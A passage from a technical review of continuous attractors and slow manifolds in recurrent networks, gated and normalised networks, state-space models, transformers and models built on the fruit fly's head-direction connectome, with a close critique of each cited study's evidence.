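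At the other extreme, the 256-unit network that Marraffa and colleagues re-examined has a ring with only one stable point and one saddle. The rings in Ságodi and colleagues' networks support the idea that such loops are common in memory networks. The count of two fixed points is less certain, because Marraffa and colleagues found the saddle with a model that describes motion on a two-dimensional surface by a pair of cubic polynomials. Such a pair can have at most nine isolated fixed points, so the model could not represent a ring with 24. Tracing the 256-unit network's own trajectories would show whether its ring has finer structure.

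### Limits of the evidence

Ságodi and colleagues describe the shape and dimension of the slow manifold in detail only for a representative set of networks. Their appendix shows the fitted rings of the others but doesn't report an eigenvalue test for each one. The claim that every solution has a slow manifold is therefore based on close analysis of some networks and fitted curves for the rest. The −20 decibel cut-off also excludes networks that learned the task badly, which may use different mechanisms.

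The linear readout rules out some solutions, such as storing the angle in the phase of a limit cycle. A fixed linear readout would output a constantly changing angle, so training would not produce such a network even though it would lose no information about the angle. A more flexible readout could also correct errors that move the state off the ring, but not drift along the ring, because once two angles have merged into the same state, no readout can separate them.

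The method also needs a clear separation between fast and slow motion. If a network holds its memory in activity that keeps changing quickly, the speed limit in step 2 discards the relevant states. If attraction to the ring is only slightly faster than drift along it, the slow parts of the trajectories do not trace a single curve. Ságodi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not work for such networks, but they argue that networks that do the task well must have this separation.

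## Gated, normalised and attention-based networks

The plain networks in the previous section recompute every unit's activity at each step, so their weights have to rebuild a stored angle hundreds of times during a delay. LSTMs and GRUs have gates that let a unit keep its old value. Some newer designs divide each unit's input by the activity of other units. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, keep their input available and look it up again. The design affects how slow the drift can be, how easily training finds a slow solution and, in some cases, whether a continuous attractor is defined at all.

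### How a gate stores a value

A GRU updates unit i by the rule

hᵢ(t) = zᵢ hᵢ(t−1) + (1 − zᵢ) cᵢ.

Here cᵢ is a candidate value, the tanh of a weighted sum of the activities and the input. The update gate zᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−xᵢ)) lies between 0 and 1, where xᵢ is another weighted sum of the activities and the input. The unit takes the candidate value when zᵢ = 0 and keeps its previous value when zᵢ = 1. In an LSTM, a forget gate similarly controls how much the network keeps of a separate memory variable, the cell state.

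If the candidate stays constant, the unit approaches it with time constant 1/|ln z|, which is roughly e^x:

| Gate input x | Gate value z | Time constant (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 55 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 404 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 2,981 |

*Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) describes an LSTM's time constant as effectively infinite when the forget gate is near 1. With a gate of 0.98, the unit still forgets within about a hundred steps, but adding 2.3 to the gate's input x makes the memory last ten times longer. The one-unit memory in the first section needed a weight within 0.0001 of 1 to change by no more than 1% in 100 steps. A gated unit achieves this with any x above about 9.2, and its gate can't make the stored value grow because the gate's value z never exceeds 1.

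A gate also makes errors in the other weights matter less. If the gate is constant and the candidate responds to the unit's own activity with slope u, the unit's eigenvalue is

z + (1 − z)u = 1 + (1 − z)(u − 1).

An error of 0.5 in u shifts an ungated unit's eigenvalue by 0.5, but shifts a gated unit's eigenvalue by only 0.0005 when z = 0.999.

### Slow units without a continuum

A GRU unit is at rest when h = c. The gate cancels out of this condition, so closing it does not move the fixed points. For example, a single unit with candidate tanh(2h) has stable points at about −0.96 and 0.96. With z = 0.999, a stored value of 0.3 grows only to 0.32 in 100 steps. It reaches 0.9 after about 3,600 steps, and from then on the unit retains little more than the sign of the original value. With z = 0.9, the drift is a hundred times faster.

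In an LSTM, the forget gate affects the value at which the cell state settles. If the cell state keeps a fraction f of its value at each step and receives a constant input a, it settles at a/(1 − f). With f = 0.99, an unwanted input of 0.001 per step eventually adds up to 0.1.

In single precision, z rounds to exactly 1 once x exceeds about 17, and the unit then holds any value perfectly. But this is not an attractor, because the unit preserves noise along with its value. Gates alone can't remove the noise that pushes the state off a ring without also affecting its position along the ring, because each gate acts on one unit, whereas the direction along a ring usually involves many units and changes from place to place. The gates must therefore work together with the recurrent weights, which again need tuning.

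Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020, *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*) calculated the eigenvalues of large gated networks with random, untrained weights. As they scaled up the weights that feed the GRU's update gates, the gate values moved closer to 0 or 1 and more eigenvalues gathered near 1. In the limit, with no bias, half of the GRU's eigenvalues equal 1. The forget gate has a similar effect in an LSTM. Such a network has hundreds of neutral directions, but storing an angle requires only one, so the network would fail the test of having one near-neutral eigenvalue per stored dimension, followed by a gap.

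They also found that the nonzero fixed points of these random GRUs are unstable, but that the instability of some weakens exponentially as the gates become more switch-like. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) shows that a network near such a state can act as an approximate integrator over a range of parameters, without any symmetry in its weights.

*Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) obtains a stronger result for a continuous-time network with true switches, which stop a unit completely when closed. Without gates, the network has no stable fixed points once its coupling strength g exceeds 1. With switches, it settles by itself at one of many marginally stable fixed points for any g between 1 and 3.27. A small weight change leaves a closed switch closed unless its input is near the threshold, so these memories don't depend on exact weights. If the switch leaks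 even slightly, as a sigmoid gate does, the frozen values drift and the fine-tuning problem returns.

### What small GRUs can do

Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, mapped the possible dynamics of GRUs with one and two units. In continuous time, the velocity of a unit is

dh/dt = (1 − z)(c − h).

A single unit can have three arrangements of fixed points: one stable point, a stable point plus one that attracts from one side only, or two stable points with an unstable one between them. The second occurs at a saddle-node bifurcation, and just before that bifurcation the network has the kind of ghost that can time a delay.

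A one-unit GRU cannot have a continuum of fixed points. Its velocity is an analytic function of the hidden state h, so if it were zero on an interval, it would be zero everywhere. But the velocity is negative at h = 2, because the candidate state never exceeds 1.

With two units, the researchers found up to 11 fixed points, five of them stable, as well as limit cycles. They found no continuum of fixed points, and the closest they came was a "pseudo-line attractor". Each unit has a curve of states on which its activity doesn't change, and the network is at rest where the two curves cross. In a pseudo-line attractor, the curves run very close together without coinciding, and the state moves slowly along the gap between them.

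Jordan and colleagues searched very small networks, which doesn't prove that larger GRUs lack continuous attractors. Larger GRUs trained on sentiment did form approximate line attractors. Jordan and colleagues also conclude that the update gate affects only speed. That is true if all the gates have the same value, but gates that differ between units can make a stable spiral unstable without moving the fixed point.

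### Dividing by the activity of the network

Gu, Su and colleagues, in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, tested a mechanism common in the brain's cortex, in which the combined activity of many neurons divides each neuron's response. Their network, the RDNN, has excitatory units R and inhibitory units G:

τ_R dR/dt = −R + (J f(R) + I)/(η + G)

τ_G dG/dt = −G + W f(R).

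The division is separate for each unit. I is the input, f is ReLU or tanh, and noise enters both equations. The weights J and W, the constants η and the time constants are all trainable and positive. When activity rises, G rises after it and reduces the drive.

A two-unit simplification shows what division can and can't do. Let each unit excite only itself, with weight J, and let the sum of the two activities divide both:

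dRᵢ/dt = Rᵢ [J/(η + R₁ + R₂) − 1].

The bracketed term is the same for both units, so the ratio R₁/R₂ never changes, while the sum settles at J − η. Every way of splitting this sum between the units is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line attractor. If J = 2 and η = 1, the sum is 1. Raising J by 1% for both units moves the line to a sum of 1.02 but keeps it intact, whereas a 1% change to both weights destroyed the two-unit line that relied on subtraction. If J rises by 1% for one unit only, the ratio grows by a factor of e every 100 time units. Division removes the need to tune the overall strength of the feedback, but the units must still match. In the RDNN itself, the units also excite each other, which in this example would pull the two activities together.

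Gu and colleagues trained the RDNN to integrate a turning speed and to hold a cued direction through a delay, the two angle tasks that Ságodi and colleagues used. They trained five networks for each of three sizes and two functions f.

### What the divisive network learned

After training on the holding task, nearly all the fixed points on the network's ring were marginal, and the eigenvalues fell into two groups, near 0 and near 1. The greatest drift speed, measured at the output, was on the order of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per step. On a circle of radius 1, the error over the longest delay of 400 steps would be at most 23 degrees at 10⁻³ per step and 2.3 degrees at 10⁻⁴.

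Gu and colleagues counted a point as marginal if its largest eigenvalue was within 0.001 of 1, which corresponds to a time constant of about 1,000 steps or more. By this criterion, the ring with two stable points in the previous section would be marginal everywhere, even though activity starting at nearly any angle on it drifts to one of those two points. The results are therefore evidence of a slow ring but not of a continuum.

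The speed also describes only part of the task. The network must output zero until the cue to respond, so during the delay it has to hold the angle in directions that don't affect the output. The analysis started from states at the end of trials, after the cue, when the output is on the circle. It therefore measured drift while the network reports the angle, and drift during the delay could be faster or slower.

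On the integration task, the GRUs and LSTMs mostly had rings of alternating stable points and saddles. The RDNNs had more saddles than stable points, along with some marginal points and limit cycles. Stable points and saddles must alternate on an attracting ring, so the excess of saddles probably means that many of the stable points were weak enough to count as marginal. The RDNNs' greatest drift speed was substantially lower than that of the gated networks. Among networks that integrated two turning speeds at once, the gated ones had a grid of stable points on the torus, while the RDNNs mostly had limit cycles.

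The researchers judged about 90% of the RDNNs to have a reliable ring, compared with fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs. Their criterion is lenient, because slow points need to cover only a quarter of the angles. The RDNN also did not integrate very accurately. With 128 units and noise, its test error was −15.6 decibels, or typically about 9 or 10 degrees, which is too high to meet the −20 decibel cut-off used by Ságodi and colleagues.

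### Subtraction instead of division

To isolate the effect of division, Gu and colleagues replaced it with subtraction:

τ_R dR/dt = −R + J f(R) + I − G,

with negative activities set to zero. On the holding task the two networks were nearly identical, with mostly marginal points and the same gap between the eigenvalues. On the integration task, the subtractive network's ring had many more stable points, usually about as many as saddles or more. The researchers suggest that a changing input switches units on and off, which alters the effective connections abruptly, while division adjusts them smoothly.

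They conclude that division is essential for a continuous memory under changing input. But the subtractive network's test error was about the same or slightly lower, so their results don't show that division is needed for accuracy. In tests of up to 2,048 steps, the RDNN's integration error kept growing as the angle diffused along its flat ring. The separate stable points of the subtractive and gated networks limited their error, as the wells did in the noisy rings described earlier. Division produced a ring closer to an ideal continuous attractor, but that ring was not the best memory over long periods.

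Gu and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the recurrent weights, the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of their squares. In networks of 256 tanh units trained to integrate, it was about 35 for the RDNN, 52 for the subtractive network and more than 240 for the GRU and LSTM. Most of the gap between the RDNN and the gated networks therefore remains when subtraction replaces division. It may come from the positive weights, since a matrix of similar positive numbers is already close to rank one. ORGaNICs, an earlier network with divisive normalisation, formed similar slow rings even though its rank grew in proportion to its size, so this kind of memory does not require a low rank.

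### Why the gated networks failed to hold an angle

Gu and colleagues could not get the GRUs and LSTMs to learn the holding task at any learning rate they tried. They attribute this to a bias towards separate stable points, which would make the remembered angle drift during the delay. But the plain networks that Ságodi and colleagues trained learned the same task with separate stable points on their rings, which is possible if the drift is slow.

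The LSTMs and GRUs of Ságodi and colleagues also had slow rings, and their errors were similar to those of the plain networks. Ságodi and colleagues do not specify which task produced these results, but the plots match those for integration. If the task was integration, the two studies agree, because the gated networks of Gu and colleagues also learned it.

If Ságodi and colleagues' gated networks also learned to hold a cue, the training settings might explain the difference:

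| | Ságodi and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates tried | 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻², 5 × 10⁻³, 10⁻³ |
| Rate chosen after | 100 updates | 10 epochs |
| Rate used | 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Length of training | 5,000 updates | 100 epochs |
| LSTM size | Half as many units as the plain networks | Same number of units as the RDNN |

The gates' starting values are a more likely cause of the failure. Gu and colleagues set the bias of the update and forget gates to 1, which gives a gate value of 0.73 if the gate has no other input. At that gate value, a unit keeps about 0.00002% of its value after the shortest delay of 50 steps, and the error signal that training sends back to the cue shrinks by a similar factor. The RDNN's units initially lose only 10% per step, so they keep 0.5% over the same delay even without recurrent excitation. A simple test would be to train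 GRUs and LSTMs with an initial gate bias of about 6, which would give a time constant of 400 steps.

Noise may have added to the difficulty. In the RDNN, the leak rate multiplies the noise, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 initially changes a unit by only 0.01 per step. If the same noise entered a GRU's hidden state directly, a unit that copied itself for 400 steps would accumulate an error with a standard deviation of 2, which is the full width of a GRU's normal activity range (−1 to 1). The GRU would then have to learn a restoring force before it could benefit from closed gates.

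A smaller learning rate might also have helped. Dinc and colleagues found that the largest workable rate falls steeply as the delay grows, and Gu and colleagues did not try rates below 10⁻³ for the gated networks. The failure therefore shows that these networks are hard to train with these settings, not that they can't hold an angle.

### Linear state-space models

Linear state-space models process a sequence with layers whose recurrent part is linear:

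h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t).

The matrix A is usually diagonal, so its diagonal entries are its eigenvalues, and training adjusts them directly instead of through thousands of interacting weights. Designers usually keep the eigenvalues' magnitudes just below 1 so that the state doesn't grow without bound. In Mamba, a model of this type, an eigenvalue has the form e^(−aΔ), and the network computes the step size Δ from the current input. When Δ is close to 0, the state barely changes, much as in a GRU with closed gates.

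A layer of this kind can store a running total as a leaky line, or several totals as a leaky plane, and its eigenvalues give the rate of drift. It can also store an angle as the direction of a two-dimensional state. If both eigenvalues are 0.999, the state shrinks to 37% of its length in 1,000 steps but its direction doesn't change. If they are 0.999 and 0.998, a stored angle of 45 degrees falls to about 20 degrees in that time. The accuracy of the stored angle therefore depends on how closely the two eigenvalues match.

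Stacking such layers doesn't create a ring of fixed points, even with nonlinear steps between them. Under a constant input, the first layer settles at a single state because all its eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude. The second layer then receives a constant input and settles too, and so on up the stack. The network has one resting state for each constant input, so it can only have approximate continuous attractors, in which activity decays towards that state. Models that feed their own output back as input, or that mix these layers with other kinds, need a separate analysis.

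### Transformers

A transformer splits a text into tokens and computes a vector for each one, called its residual stream, which every layer adds to. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to this vector, so the model doesn't have to carry a hidden state through a delay. To use a number from 400 tokens ago, it looks the number up instead of holding it in persistent activity. The stored vectors of earlier tokens don't drift, though the model may still fail to retrieve the right one.

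Gu and colleagues note that the search for fixed points doesn't apply to a transformer, because it has no rule that computes the next hidden state from the previous one. They did train one transformer, Autoformer, on their tasks, and it failed to learn them. Autoformer is a forecasting model that averages its input over time and looks for periodic patterns, so its failure is weak evidence about other transformers.

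*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) treats a transformer's layers as steps in time. The state is the residual stream of the last token in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. The researchers found the two principal components of these states across layers and texts. They then ran a single prompt, replaced the state at a chosen layer with a point on a grid in the plane of those components, and followed its path through the later layers.

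States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back towards the path of the undisturbed prompt. States displaced at layer 0 often ended far from that path, and those displaced at layer 31, the last layer, did even worse. The researchers describe the recovery as attractor-like and suggest that the model corrects errors in its own activity.

The recovery is not evidence of a continuous memory, because a push along the manifold of a continuous attractor would have lasted. Here, states placed all over a plane moved back towards one path, so the model was losing the displacement. The recovery may also come from the prompt, because the other tokens' vectors were undisturbed and every later layer could read them again. Each replacement also removed whatever the original state held outside the plane, so it was a much cruder disturbance than a push. A state displaced at the last layer has almost no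 layers left in which to recover.

Fixed points are also hard to define in Llama, because a fixed point requires a single update rule and each layer has its own weights. A state that layer 7 leaves unchanged may change at layer 8. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) make this point in *Chaos in reason* by separating one token's path through the layers from the path of the newest token's state as the model writes. They call the layer-to-layer map non-autonomous, meaning that its rule changes from step to step. Some transformers apply the same layer repeatedly, so one could look for ordinary fixed points in them.

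The second path does follow one rule, because the model uses the same weights for each new token. For a context window of fixed length, the state is the whole window, and the model drops the oldest token and adds a new one at each step. A fixed point would then be a window filled with one repeated token, which the model continues with the same token. The vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many such windows and they can't form a continuum. Jaca and colleagues found that small changes to the starting vectors made paths diverge suddenly, which they interpret as chaos. A continuous attractor would preserve such differences without amplifying them.

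### Classifiers with no loop

The broadest claim concerns networks without recurrence. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors*, suggest that continuous attractors may be ubiquitous in neural networks. They start with a sound mathematical condition for recurrent networks. If the Jacobian of the velocity has rank at most r everywhere, and exactly r at some fixed point, the fixed points near that point form a surface of dimension n − r, where n is the number of units. They acknowledge that this surface may not attract nearby states.

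Tian and colleagues instead ran their experiments on ordinary image classifiers, which turn an image into one score per class. The Jacobian of such a network is not square and has no eigenvalues, so they computed its singular values, which measure how much the Jacobian stretches an input in different directions. In one example, the two largest values were 30.03 and 8.63 and the smallest was 1.80. They found similar spreads across five combinations of network and dataset, and took them as a sign of approximate continuous attractors.

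The classifier takes in an image and outputs a list of scores, which it can't process again as an input, so it has no fixed points. Singular values also have no neutral value in such a network, because multiplying all the scores by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes every singular value ten times larger. Even in a recurrent network, singular values can't replace eigenvalues. The two-variable line attractor in the section on sentiment classifiers, x′ = x + y and y′ = y/2, has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, but its singular values are about 1.46 and 0.34.

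Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived a gap between singular values from a gap between eigenvalues. Their measurements show that trained classifiers respond much more strongly to some changes in an image than to others. This difference in sensitivity is a property of a single pass through the network, and it would matter for memory only in a network whose output could serve as its next input, such as an image autoencoder.

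## Networks built on the fly's compass wiring

Most of the networks described so far began with random connections that training could adjust freely. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) instead used the connections of the fruit fly's head-direction circuit, which electron microscopy had mapped in four flies. They trained networks with this wiring to hold a heading, then changed the weights slightly and measured how much the memory degraded.

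### The circuit and the model

A fly's EPG neurons, or compass neurons, carry a bump of activity that follows its heading. There are fewer than 50 of them, in eight groups around a ring. Δ7 neurons inhibit them, PEN neurons shift the bump when the fly turns, and ER neurons deliver visual signals. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* confirms that this circuit has the core components of a ring attractor. *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (Kim, 2017) reports that when researchers used light to replace the bump with an artificial one, the circuit maintained the new one.

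The reconstructions contain 409 to 434 neurons and 15,440 to 28,942 connections. Yad and Nabila gave each neuron j an activity hⱼ and updated it twice per time step:

hⱼ ← ½hⱼ + ½(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ max(0, hᵢ) + uⱼ), with Wᵢⱼ = sᵢ gᵢ κ Cᵢⱼ.

Here Cᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron i to neuron j, sᵢ is +1 for excitatory cells and −1 for inhibitory ones, κ is a common scale, and u contains the cue and a constant background input. Training leaves the synapse counts and signs fixed and adjusts only the background inputs, the cue and readout weights, and the gain gᵢ, which multiplies all of neuron i's outgoing connections. In half of the networks each neuron had its own gain, and in the other half all neurons of the same type shared one.

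For five steps, the network receives a cue giving the sine and cosine of a heading. It must then report that heading from its compass neurons without further information. Guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

### A nearly neutral ring

Thirty-six of the 40 networks learned the task, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees after a short delay of 40 steps. The four failures all came from one random seed, on the wiring of two of the flies. After 200 steps, the median error was 2 to 5 degrees for networks with one gain per neuron and 9 to 21 degrees for networks with one gain per cell type.

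The median of the slowest eigenvalue per step was between 0.998 and 1.014 in all eight combinations of fly and gain type. Over 40 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.998 shrinks a displacement by 8%, and one of 1.014 enlarges it by 74%. If the eigenvalue were 1.014 all along the ring, headings that began 10 degrees apart would be 17 degrees apart at the end of the delay. These networks had errors of about 1 degree, so either the expanding stretches of the ring are short or the growth changes something other than the heading, such as the height of the bump.

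Thirty-one of the networks passed the preregistered test for a ring attractor, but the researchers did not push any of them off the ring to measure the return. They calculated the return from the two largest eigenvalues, requiring the ratio ln λ₂ / ln λ₁ to be at least 5. This ratio becomes very large whenever λ₁ is close to 1, however slow the return is. One pilot network passed with eigenvalues of 1.000 and 0.997, although a displacement in its second direction takes 333 steps to shrink to 37%, eight times as long as the delay. Another passed after the researchers silenced its Δ7 neurons, with eigenvalues of 1.028 and 0.982, so a displacement grows in its first direction faster than one shrinks in its second. Meeting the criteria is good evidence of slow motion but weaker evidence of attraction.

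### Shuffled wiring

In the pilot, Yad and Nabila also trained networks on shuffled versions of one fly's wiring. The shuffles preserved each neuron's number of connections, and the most thorough one moved 70% of the connections.

| Wiring | Error after 40 steps (degrees) | Error after 200 steps | Slowest eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, gain per neuron | 0.6–0.7 | 4.4–5.3 | 1.000 | 0.986–0.997 |
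| Real, gain per cell type | 1.1–1.2 | 17.5–18.0 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.976–0.981 |
| 25% shuffled | 3.6–8.9 | 13.5–32.9 | 0.900–0.986 | 0.665–0.824 |
| Maximally shuffled | 1.0–4.9 | 3.6–9.3 | 0.948–0.997 | 0.652–0.777 |

Maximally shuffled networks stored the heading on a distorted loop that persistent homology did not classify as a ring. They were still about as accurate as the real wiring after 200 steps, and more accurate than the real wiring with cell-type gains. Their second eigenvalue was much lower, so their state returns to the loop within a few steps. If an approximate continuous attractor is defined as a slow manifold that strongly attracts nearby states, the shuffled networks are better examples than the real wiring.

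One maximally shuffled network had a slowest eigenvalue of 0.948, a time constant of 19 steps. Its drift should be complete after 200 steps, yet its error was only 9 degrees. About ten evenly spaced resting points would produce an error of that size, so the network probably stored headings at separate, fairly closely spaced points.

The pilot covers only one fly and two or three seeds for each kind of network, and the researchers did not run the larger set of shuffles they had registered. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, warns that such comparisons are biased if a modeller tunes unmeasured quantities, such as cell excitability, on the real wiring and then reuses them for the shuffled wiring. In Liu's model of the compass, a persistent bump required the real arrangement of connections even when each wiring had its own tuning. Liu's result is compatible with the pilot's, because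 a distorted loop can store a heading without the regular bump that Liu looked for.

### Changing every weight by 1%

Yad and Nabila then multiplied all the weights of trained networks by a common factor and tested them again without retraining. Changing the weights by 1% in either direction raised the error after 40 steps to between 10 and 28 degrees. A 2% change raised it to between 21 and 51 degrees.

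The eigenvalues explain much of this. Suppose a displacement along the ring feeds back through the weights of the active neurons with strength w. Each update multiplies the displacement by (1 + w)/2, and each step has two updates, so the eigenvalue per step is ((1 + w)/2)². At w = 1 the eigenvalue is 1, and the displacement neither grows nor shrinks. Lowering all the weights by 1% from there reduces the eigenvalue to 0.99, and a displacement from a resting point then shrinks by a third in 40 steps.

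The size of this movement in degrees depends on the distance to the stable points. With n evenly spaced stable points, the average distance to the nearest one is 90/n degrees, so the heading moves by about 30/n degrees. Errors of 10 to 28 degrees therefore suggest that the changed networks had only one to three stable points, though the study did not count them. At a change of 2%, the worst error exceeded 45 degrees, the most that two evenly spaced stable points could produce after unlimited time. That network either had a single stable point or had lost its ring.

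The shuffled networks were about as sensitive. With maximal shuffling, the larger of the two errors at ±1% ranged from 8 to 24 degrees, compared with 12 to 26 for the real wiring. Their fast return to the loop did not protect the memory, because it does not slow drift along the loop.

### How few neurons can hold a heading

The small size of the circuit need not be the cause of this sensitivity. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) proved in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* that a ring of as few as four neurons can hold any heading exactly if its excitation has the right strength, so a ring of eight groups is not inherently limited to eight or sixteen headings.

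Their model has N units with evenly spaced preferred headings θⱼ. The weight between units j and k is

J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ),

where J_I sets a uniform inhibition and J_E sets the strength of local excitation. Units with negative input are silent, so only some of the ring is active at any time, and the active units form a linear network. With the right J_E, this linear network has one neutral eigenvalue and is a line attractor that covers a short arc of headings. At the end of the arc, one unit falls silent at the moment when another becomes active on the opposite side of the bump, and the next line attractor takes over. The ring consists of N such segments.

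There are N − 3 values of J_E that work, one for each possible number of active units. Their formula gives 27.3, 8, 4, 2.67 and 2.16 for eight units. Between these values, the ring has N stable headings with N unstable ones between them. Near a stable heading, the bump moves towards it at the rate

λ = (J_E/J\* − 1)/τ,

where J\* is the optimal value for the number of units then active, and τ is the time constant of a unit, which Noorman and colleagues set to 0.1 seconds.

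In a ring of eight units with J\* = 4 and excitation 1% too weak, the bump drifts towards the nearest of eight headings with a time constant of 10 seconds, and the average error after 4 seconds is about 4 degrees. Turns slower than about 2 degrees per second do not move the bump past the next resting point. Four seconds is 40 time constants of a unit, roughly the same as 40 steps of the trained networks, whose errors after a 1% change were 10 to 28 degrees. The regular ring has smaller errors because its symmetry guarantees eight evenly spaced resting points. Irregular wiring can leave far fewer, so the heading can drift further.

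In the model, the range of J_E that keeps drift below a given limit grows in proportion to N, and so does resistance to noise. Small rings can therefore match large ones in precision but need more accurate tuning.

### Training with noise

Including weight changes in training can prepare a network for them. Yad and Nabila trained networks with four disturbances at once: random changes to the overall weight scale (with a standard deviation of 3% at the highest level), random changes to individual synapses, random removal of synapses, and noise in the activity. They then tested the networks without noise.

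| Noise level in training | Error on own weights (degrees) | Error with all weights 5% weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 11.7 | 25 |
| 1 | 21.4 | 22 |

At the highest noise level, weakening the weights by 5% barely changes the error, which is already 21 degrees with the weights intact. A ring with four evenly spaced resting points would have about the same long-run error. A plausible explanation is that noise favoured a few deep wells, which survive weight changes as discrete attractors do, over a nearly flat ring, which does not. Counting the resting points at each noise level would test this.

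The trade-off may be less severe than the table suggests. The researchers did not vary the four disturbances separately, so one of them may cause most of the loss of precision and another most of the gain in robustness. The fixed wiring also limits which solutions training can reach. Ságodi and colleagues trained all the weights of their networks with noise in the activity, and many of those networks had errors of a few degrees. However, the test favours the noisy networks because their training included changes to the overall weight scale. The noise experiments were exploratory and used three seeds per level.

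### Another fly's wiring

Real fly brains differ from one another by more than 1%. To test how much this matters, Yad and Nabila matched the neurons of each pair of flies one to one and moved the trained gains and other parameters from one fly's wiring to the other's. The median error for each pair was between 82 and 92 degrees, no better than guessing. Rescaling all the weights by the best common factor reduced the median only from 87 to 83 degrees, so the failure comes from the pattern of connections, not their overall strength.

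Networks trained on one database of a male fly's wiring had errors of 13 to 74 degrees even when tested on another database of the same fly. The first database omits weak connections, about a fifth of the total, that the second includes.

In networks trained with moderate noise, refitting about 30 gains, one per cell type, on the new wiring reduced the median error from 45 to 8 degrees when the old and new wiring came from the same fly and differed only in which weak connections they left out. When the new wiring came from another fly, refitting reduced the error only from 88 to 57 degrees. Using different synapse-detection software on the same fly was about as harmful as switching to another fly.

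Training succeeded on the wiring of all four flies, so none of them has wiring unfit for a ring attractor. Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024), in *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, reduced the circuit to eight symmetric units and looked for four factors that would make it an exact ring attractor by scaling the connections within and between EPG and Δ7 neurons. With four units active, the weights must preserve two patterns of activity. One is symmetric and sets the height of the bump. The other is positive on one side and negative on the other, and varying its amount moves the bump through 45 degrees. Biswas and colleagues found that rescaling the weights by cell type can compensate for departures from these conditions.

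*From Synapses to Dynamics* likewise describes a model, tuned only at the level of cell types, that "robustly exhibits" attractor dynamics on irregular wiring and integrates turning speeds accurately. Robustness here means that tuning succeeds on imperfect wiring, but the transplants show that one set of tuned values stops working when the wiring changes.

### How a brain could stay tuned

A fly's own synapses can adjust, so it does not have to use another fly's settings. Renart, Song and Wang (2003), *Robust Spatial Working Memory through Homeostatic Synaptic Scaling in Heterogeneous Cortical Networks*, studied one such process in a ring of 1,024 excitatory spiking neurons. When the neurons' resting voltages varied with a standard deviation of 1 millivolt, the bump drifted to one of two places on the ring. After 5 seconds, 19 of 20 remembered positions would have appeared to be at one of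 those two places.

They then let each neuron scale all its excitatory inputs by a factor g that follows

τ_g dg/dt = −g (r − r_target),

where r is the neuron's firing rate. A neuron that fires more than its long-term target weakens its inputs, and one that fires less strengthens them. Changes of a few per cent were enough to remove almost all the systematic drift, which left only the slow diffusion caused by noise. The method worked even when the target rates themselves varied by 50% between neurons.

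The scaling requires varied experience. It worked with eight remembered positions spread around the ring but failed with four, because neurons between those four positions fired too little, strengthened their inputs and became attractors. In experiments scaling takes hours to days, so Renart and colleagues calculated its end result instead of simulating it. Because it is this slow, it can correct lasting differences between cells but not a change that happens during a single memory.

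A further difficulty for the fly is that an incorrect J_E affects every unit equally in the eight-unit ring of Noorman and colleagues. If the fly faces all directions equally often, every unit then has the same average firing rate, and equalising the rates would not correct J_E. Scaling would help only if the target rate happened to match the right excitation.

Other mechanisms respond more directly to drift. Gu and Lim (2022), in *Unsupervised learning for robust working memory*, tested a rule that changes synapses to counteract rapid changes in activity. By itself, this rule restored the memory of a graded value after they disturbed the connections. For remembered positions, it could leave an irregular pattern, while homeostatic scaling recovered a smooth one only after some kinds of disturbance. *Balanced cortical microcircuitry for spatial working memory based on corrective feedback control*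 proposes a circuit in which excitation and inhibition are equally strong but act at different speeds, so changes in activity trigger feedback that opposes them. *Synaptic mechanisms of interference in working memory* notes that synapses that strengthen temporarily with use slow the drift of a bump, and that models often assume homeostatic scaling acts faster than experiments show.

### Drift in living flies

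Noorman and colleagues recorded the compass neurons of flies walking on a ball in darkness. When a fly stood still, the bump mostly stayed where it was and did not tend to settle at 8 or 16 preferred headings. This rules out a coarse compass but not a slightly mistuned one, because the analysis of preferred headings used stops of at most 2 seconds. In that time, an excitation error of 1% would move the bump by only about 2 degrees in the eight-unit model.

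Yad and Nabila used published recordings of 15 flies to measure how much the difference between the bump's position and the fly's heading changed over 40 seconds. The mean squared change was 40 square radians in darkness and 5 with a bright visual cue. The typical change in darkness was 6.4 radians, about a full turn, so after 40 seconds the bump held almost no information about the original heading.

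The flies were turning for part of the time, so much of this probably comes from accumulated errors in tracking the turns rather than from drift of the memory itself. When the flies were not turning, the bump's position diffused in darkness with a coefficient of 0.047 square radians per second, which would produce only about 4 of the 40 square radians. With the bright cue, the coefficient was 0.023, which the researchers treat as measurement error. Subtracting this leaves 0.024, which would mean a typical error of about 25 degrees after 4 seconds, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The researchers did not compare the trained networks with the flies because the networks contain no noise and so do not diffuse.

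### What "functionally robust" can mean

Ságodi and colleagues conclude from Fenichel's theorem that continuous attractors are "functionally robust" over the time that matters for behaviour. The compass networks give one measure of how small a weight change must be for this to hold. A 1% change is already too large to keep the error within a few degrees after 40 steps, but the network is still robust enough if an error of 25 degrees is acceptable or if the fly sees a landmark every few seconds.

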